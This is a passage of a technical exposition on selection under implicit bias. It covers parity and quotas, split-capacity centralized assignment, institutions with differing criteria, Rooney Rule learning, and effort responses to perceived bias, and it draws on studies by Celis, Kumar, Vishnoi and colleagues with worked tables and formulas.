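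Parity raised total true quality at every level of bias. The constrained employer did about equally well however strong the bias was, while the unconstrained employer did much worse as bias increased.

If the gap in scores were real, the first measure would be the right one, and parity would cost the employer value.

Under very strong bias, strict parity also leaves some places empty. At a bias factor of 0.1, a typical affected candidate in these simulations scores about 3 points, barely enough to cover the cost of an interview. The employer therefore hires few affected candidates, and parity limits it to equally few from the other group. A quota that guarantees the affected group a minimum share is more flexible. Measured by true quality, the best quota was around one half, the group's share of the pool, although under very strong bias a somewhat lower quota did better.

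### Why a floor on totals can leave the worse places

When several institutions admit from one ranking, a group can get its full share of places and still miss out on the institutions its members prefer. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which the highest scorer chooses an institution first, then the next highest, until the places run out. India assigns more than 50,000 engineering students a year through a central system of this general kind.

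In the 1,000-person pool from section 2, the groups are equal, true values are uniform between 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. Suppose that institutions A and B each have 250 of the 500 places and that everyone prefers A.

| Rule | Affected candidates at A | Affected candidates at B | Average true value at A | Average true value at B | Total true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0 | 167 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 361 |
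| At least 250 affected candidates in total | 0 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 375 |
| At least 125 at each institution | 125 | 125 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 375 |

The floor on totals selects the best 500 people, but the 250 unaffected ones all score above 0.5 and the 250 affected ones all score below it. The unaffected candidates therefore choose first and fill A. A's students average 0.75 in true value, instead of 0.875 without bias, and B's average is higher than it would be without bias. The utility ratio doesn't show this shift because total true value is still as high as it can be.

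The algorithm of Celis and colleagues splits each institution's capacity between the groups in proportion to their shares of the pool, then runs the usual procedure separately for each group. Affected candidates therefore compete only with one another for their group's places at each institution. The algorithm doesn't require the value of β, and candidates gain nothing by misreporting their preferences.

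Without floors, the loss of true value is proved to match section 2's formula for any number of institutions when the groups are equal, talent is uniform and half the pool is selected. An affected candidate's chance of getting their first choice is at most about β times an unaffected candidate's. With split capacity, both the utility ratio and the ratio of the groups' chances of a first choice approach 1 as the numbers grow. This holds for any distribution of true value and any strength of bias, as long as the two groups have the same distributions of true value and of preferences, and all institutions place the same value on any given candidate.

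The guarantee about first choices is weak when there are many institutions. For p institutions of equal size and K places in total, its error term scales roughly as p²/√K. With 33 institutions, that term falls below 1 only if there are more than a million places, so the evidence for realistic sizes comes from simulations.

Celis and colleagues used scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and the capacities of 33 leading programmes. The data did not include students' preferences, so the researchers generated them as random departures from a common ranking of programmes. With split capacity, the group less likely to get a first choice always had at least 90 per cent of the other group's chance, compared with at most 50 per cent under a floor on totals. When students largely agreed about which programmes were best, the floor on totals did no better on this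 measure than no floor.

Splitting capacity is less attractive if the groups want different institutions. Suppose that, in the example above, all affected candidates preferred B and all unaffected candidates preferred A. Everyone selected could have their first choice, but splitting capacity would send half of each group to the institution they did not prefer. The groups' chances would still be equal, so the ratio would be 1. In a simulation with five institutions, Celis and colleagues varied how far the groups' preferences differed. The ratio stayed above 0.75 with split capacity and below 0.7 with a floor on totals, but it does not measure how many people got the institution they wanted.

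They also tested a softer version that reserves only part of each institution's proportional split and opens the remaining places to everyone. It improved the affected group's chances by less but gives institutions more freedom.

### Two institutions with different criteria

Institutions that choose independently may also disagree about who is best. Kumar and Vishnoi give each candidate two independent qualities, both uniform between 0 and 1. The first institution, which all candidates prefer, judges only the first quality. The second institution weights the first quality by γ and the second by 1 − γ. Both institutions multiply affected candidates' scores by the same β.

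The table applies the model to equal groups, with β = 0.85 and each institution taking a tenth of the pool. Its last two columns compare the average value of each institution's intake, by that institution's own criteria, with the average it would get if neither institution were biased.

| Weight γ on the shared quality | Unaffected candidates selected | Affected candidates selected | First institution's value | Second institution's value |
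|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9% | 7.1% | −2.8% | −2.4% |
| 0.4 | 30.1% | 9.9% | −2.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 | 26.5% | 13.5% | −2.8% | +0.7% |

When the two institutions use identical criteria, the second gains slightly from bias because the first leaves strong affected candidates available. When the criteria are unrelated, those candidates are no better than anyone else by the second institution's standards, and it loses 2.4 per cent through its own bias.

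Disagreement also lowers the affected group's share of places. Two institutions that each admit a tenth of the pool together take the top fifth of one ranking if they use the same criterion. If their criteria are unrelated, each takes roughly the top tenth of its own ranking, and when talent is uniform, bias excludes more of the affected group at this stricter cutoff. When the institutions together take 2 per cent of the pool and β = 0.98, an affected candidate is 34 per cent as likely as an unaffected one to get a place under identical criteria, but only 0.5 per cent as likely under unrelated ones.

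This result depends on the distribution of talent. Under a power law, a very selective institution gives affected candidates about β^θ times other candidates' chance of selection at any cutoff (section 2). Two such institutions would therefore produce about the same ratio whether their criteria were identical or unrelated.

Kumar and Vishnoi use the model to compare reducing bias with making the criteria more alike. In the middle row of the table, the ratio of the affected group's selection rate to the other group's is 0.33, which is 64 per cent of what it would be with identical criteria. The institutions could raise this percentage to 80 by increasing either β from 0.85 to 0.91 or γ from 0.4 to 0.64.

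Of these two measures, only reducing bias works when the criteria are almost unrelated. At β = 0.85, raising γ does not change the affected group's share until γ passes about 0.09. Reducing bias also helps more when the criteria are unrelated than when they are identical, at least if bias is moderate and the institutions together take about half of the pool. The ratio of selection rates is then about β² for unrelated criteria and β for identical ones, so raising β from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the ratio from 0.64 to 0.81 for unrelated criteria and from 0.8 to 0.9 for identical ones.

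Making criteria more alike has drawbacks that the ratio does not measure. The second institution may have good reasons to value a different quality, and the hiring-vendor study in section 9 found that employers using the same vendor tended to reject the same people. If bias is strong enough to shut the affected group out of the first institution, greater agreement can even lower the group's share. Reserving a proportional share of places at each institution equalizes selection rates for any values of β and γ.

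### A panel that learns from its choices

Section 3 judged the Rooney Rule by a single shortlist, but a panel that has to look closely at affected candidates may discover that it undervalues them. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, model a panel whose bias factor varies from round to round, with an average of x/(x + y). After each round, the panel learns the true total value of its shortlist and updates x:

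$$x_{\text{new}}=x\times\frac{\text{total true value of the shortlist}}{\text{total score of the shortlist}}$$

The number y stays fixed. When the shortlist contains affected candidates, its true value exceeds its score, so x rises and the bias weakens.

Suppose x and y both start at 2, so the average bias factor is 0.5. The panel shortlists two people from a large pool with uniform talent, where the best candidates in each group are worth almost 1. Without the rule, both finalists are almost certainly unaffected, so their scores match their true values and the panel learns nothing. With the rule, one finalist is an affected candidate who scored about 0.5. The shortlist is worth about 2 but scored about 1.5, so x rises to 2.67 and the average bias factor to 0.57. If the bias factor equals its average in every round, the average reaches about 0.84 after ten rounds.

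Celis and colleagues prove that under the rule, the speed of learning depends on the shortlist's length and the affected group's share of the pool, but not on the pool's size. Longer shortlists slow learning because one affected candidate changes the total less. Without the rule, the speed of learning falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of candidates. The rule could therefore be worth adopting even if it slightly lowers the value of the first few shortlists.

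This contrast holds only if true value has a maximum. Under a power law with θ = 2 and β = 0.5, affected candidates already get a fifth of the places when the groups are the same size (section 2), so a panel would learn even without the rule.

The model also assumes that the panel sees true performance. If its members rate performance with the same bias as applications, the two totals are equal and the bias doesn't change. The update can never strengthen the bias, but a real panel might become more biased after one disappointing hire. Celis and colleagues add that the model doesn't apply to panels that are openly prejudiced or that interview affected candidates only as a formality.

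They tested the idea with 76 online workers, who chose ten tiles out of 100 in each of 25 rounds. Half the tiles were red, with nearly accurate scores, and half were blue, with scores about two thirds of their true value. After each round, participants saw the true values of the tiles they had chosen, and their bonus depended on those values. About half of the participants had to choose at least one blue tile.

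Over the last 15 rounds, participants under the rule chose 4.0 blue tiles on average, compared with 2.5 for the others. Even without counting the required tile, they chose 0.5 more. The best strategy would have been to choose about five.

However, the rule did not increase true value. Participants under the rule earned 87 per cent of what someone who knew the bias could have earned, and the others earned 89 per cent. Ignoring the bias and taking the ten highest scores, which would nearly always be red, would have earned about 95 per cent.

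The shortfall under the rule came from the red tiles. Participants under the rule chose fewer of them but got less value from each, although the red scores were nearly accurate. Carelessness could explain this better than the rule does. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a small requirement can change later choices, but weak evidence about how much value a real panel would gain or lose. The researchers built the bias into the scores, so participants had to correct a number rather than their own attitudes.

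### How expected rewards affect effort

Bias that candidates expect to face after selection can create a real gap in merit between groups beforehand. If women expect lower pay than men from the same degree, they have less reason to spend a year preparing for the entrance exam. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models this as a contest in which candidates choose how much effort to make, and effort produces merit. The institution measures merit perfectly, treats everyone alike and selects the candidates with the most merit.

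All candidates start with equal ability, and the groups differ only in what they expect to gain from a place. In the main example, the values that unaffected candidates put on a place are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of affected candidates between 0 and ρ, where ρ is below 1. In a large pool, everyone who values a place above some threshold t makes exactly the effort t, because that is the least effort that wins a place, and everyone else makes none.

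With the affected group's share b, the remaining share a and the selection rate s, the threshold is

$$t=\frac{\rho\,(1-s)}{a\rho+b}$$

provided ρ is at least 1 − s/a. If ρ is lower, no affected candidate competes, and t is 1 − s/a.

This cutoff matches the one a biased ranking produces in section 2's uniform model, with ρ in place of β. A fair contest with unequal expected rewards therefore selects the same share of each group as an unfair ranking of equally good candidates. An experiment that changed the names on applications would find bias in the ranking but not in the contest, because the contest's groups really do differ in merit by the time the institution evaluates them.

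Celis and colleagues fitted the model to the 2024 JEE Advanced, the exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The exam was passed by 28.9 per cent of male candidates and 19.4 per cent of female candidates, which implies a ρ of 0.88. In the uniform model, a biased exam with a β of 0.88 would give the same pass rates.

Unequal expectations also lower the average merit of those selected. With equal groups and a selection rate of 10 per cent, it is 0.9 if both groups expect the same reward, but 0.8 if ρ is 0.8. The affected group then gets essentially no places, and the unaffected candidates don't have to work as hard because they face less competition. To satisfy the four-fifths rule at this selection rate, ρ would have to be at least 0.976.

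Reserving places has a different effect here than in a fixed pool. If each group competes separately for its proportional share, the thresholds are 1 − s for unaffected candidates and ρ(1 − s) for affected ones. At a selection rate of 10 per cent and ρ = 0.8, these are 0.9 and 0.72. Their average, 0.81, is slightly higher than the open contest's 0.8, even though the gap in merit is real. Affected candidates start competing because they now have a chance, and unaffected candidates have to work harder for fewer places.

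The gain disappears when expectations differ too much. At ρ = 0.5, separate contests give an average merit of 0.675, while the open contest still gives 0.8, so reserving places lowers average merit by about 16 per cent. Raising the affected group's expected reward avoids this trade-off. Celis and colleagues suggest measures such as more flexible working hours and affordable childcare, which would make the jobs that follow selection more valuable to women. An admissions office can't do much about either, and the model doesn't include what they would cost an employer.

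In this simplified contest model, candidates know how both groups value a place and calculate their best response, and those who don't expect to win make no effort. The institution's benefit is measured by merit at the time of selection. If the effort goes into exam technique that is useless afterwards, a lower threshold wastes less of everyone's time without any loss to the institution. If the effort builds skills that people later use, the institution loses true value that a better scoring system could not recover, because the affected candidates never acquired those skills.
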